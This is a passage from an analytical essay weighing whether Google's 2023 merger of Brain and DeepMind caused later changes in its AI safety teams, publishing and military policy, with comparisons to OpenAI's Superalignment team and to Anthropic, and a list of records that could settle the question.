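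The changes of 2026 are harder to classify. After 2023, researchers from the two laboratories still worked on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google then concentrated Gemini's leaders in California, which could be seen as completing the merger. But Google was also months late with its flagship model, and might well have replaced DeepMind's head for that reason even if the laboratories had never merged.

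Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* describes Google as gradually reducing DeepMind's autonomy since buying the laboratory in 2014. Some of that autonomy remained after the merger. Fortune (2025) wrote that the reorganized unit was focused "almost squarely" on models that could keep pace with OpenAI's, but Cai's sources said that staff under some senior leaders had unusual freedom to do research not directly connected to training Gemini. Those leaders included Dean and Oriol Vinyals, the original technical co-leads of Gemini, who both left in August 2026. Google did not immediately say what would happen to their teams' projects. If those projects now end, the departures would be a more direct cause than the merger three years earlier.

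Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, also has a lot of influence over Gemini, though he holds no executive post. One of Cai's sources said he has pushed the company to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. Google's safety framework treats AI that greatly speeds up AI research as a danger. Brin's influence grew after ChatGPT's release brought him back to active work. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* reported that Kavukcuoglu now leads Gemini from the desk next to Brin's.

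The responsibility team's move to global affairs was probably part of the same reorganization. On 6 August 2026, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would leave Google DeepMind for Google's corporate structure, according to Cai, who did not name the teams. However, "nontechnical" does not describe the responsibility team well, because its staff test models for weapons risks.

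Google made a very similar move in 2022, before the merger. It put the Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of global affairs to centralize governance across its products, and some members were worried then too (BTW Media). Since that team had never belonged to DeepMind, the 2026 transfer may have more to do with how Google likes to organize such work than with the merger.

To separate these explanations, we can ask whether Google's leaders could and would have made the same decision about a separate DeepMind. Google could have dropped its weapons pledge without the merger, because the pledge covered the whole company. It would also have been under pressure to sign the Pentagon agreement, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar ones, as Nolan reported.

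But the merger may have affected whose work the Pentagon got. According to Hassabis, when Google bought DeepMind, the two companies agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. If Brain had built Google's main model alone, Google could have sold it to the military without including DeepMind's work. Gemini came from both laboratories, so nobody could separate DeepMind's contribution. A joint project without a merger would have caused the same problem, but two separate laboratories might at least have negotiated over it.

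### What came before and what came after

The merger cannot have caused changes that began before anyone planned it. A change soon after April 2023 could be an effect of the merger, but it could also be an effect of ChatGPT, which was then only a few months old. The merger could also have made a much later change possible, but such a change is more likely to have other causes.

| Change | When it began or became public | Most likely main cause |
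|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on language models | By spring 2022 | Better models |
| Faster product reviews at Google | December 2022 to March 2023 | Competition with OpenAI |
| Holding back research papers | February 2023 at Google; reported at Google DeepMind in April 2025 | Competition, with Gemini making more subjects sensitive |
| DeepMind staff working on Google's main model | Shortly before April 2023 | Competition and shared computing power; the merger made it permanent |
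| Growth of the AGI safety team | 2023 and 2024 | Growth of the field; the merger's effect is unknown |
| Responsible AI staff moved next to Gemini's developers | April 2024 | The merger |
| Published rules for dangerous capabilities | May 2024 | Similar rules across the industry |
| Alignment research on current Gemini models | Mostly after August 2024 | Better models, with access through the merger |
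| End of the weapons pledge | February 2025 | A decision by Google's leaders |
| Responsibility team moved to global affairs | September 2026 | A decision by Google's leaders |

The third column is a judgment, and other answers would be reasonable for some rows. Someone who thinks Brain and DeepMind would never have built Gemini together without a merger should give the merger more credit for the access to Gemini and more blame for the secrecy.

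The merger also had drawbacks that are hard to show in the table. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees in 2024 and found that combining the AI teams had left employees frustrated, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. Such frustration can lead people to leave or lose interest in a project, but the article does not show how much it affected safety researchers.

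### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had no merger in the same years, but its main team for long-term safety did much worse than DeepMind's. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". DeepMind's team grew throughout the ten months that Superalignment existed.

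So a company can neglect its safety researchers without merging with anyone. But OpenAI is a poor guide to what DeepMind would have done without the merger. OpenAI had started the race with ChatGPT, while Google was reacting to it, and OpenAI depended on outside investors, while DeepMind had Google's money. Sutskever, as a board member, had also supported Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, so the team's end may have had as much to do with a fight over who ran the company as with product pressure.

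Anthropic is a more encouraging comparison. It sells chatbots and competes directly with Google, yet it has kept a large safety staff, and it published rules for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, eight months before Google did. It also refused the Pentagon's terms. Competition evidently doesn't force every company to make the same decisions. However, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and they hired people who shared their concerns. DeepMind had many such people too, but it belonged to a company with a huge search business to protect. Who founded and owned the two laboratories could explain all of the difference between them in 2026, without the merger.

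The three companies also affect one another, which complicates any comparison between them. If the merger contributed to Nicholas Carlini's departure for Anthropic, for example, it weakened safety research at DeepMind and strengthened it at Anthropic, so comparing the two would count the loss twice. Leike also moved to Anthropic, from OpenAI. Companies can also copy one another's safety rules.

### Records that would give a better answer

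Google could settle a good deal of this without revealing how it trains Gemini. The most useful records would cover each year since about 2020, for Brain as well as DeepMind, and would include:

- the number of people in each safety and ethics team, with new hires counted separately from transfers
- the computing power each team asked for and received, and its share of the laboratory's total
- the number of papers each team submitted for approval, and how many Google refused, delayed or asked the authors to change
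- the share of each team's time that went to Gemini
- the date on which testers first received each model, what they recommended, and what managers decided.

The years before 2023 matter most because they show whether a problem began before the merger. For instance, if DeepMind refused 5% of safety papers in 2021, 10% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, refusals were already rising before the merger. A jump from 5% in 2022 to 15% in the second half of 2023 would be much stronger evidence that the merger was responsible, especially if papers from Brain's former staff did not show the same jump. Google had already changed its publishing rules for Brain in February 2023.

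Records from OpenAI and Anthropic would help show how much of any change was common to the industry. Interviews could help too, since a count of refused papers would leave out papers that researchers decided not to write. Google could let an independent researcher examine the records and publish only the totals, which would protect the details of unpublished work.
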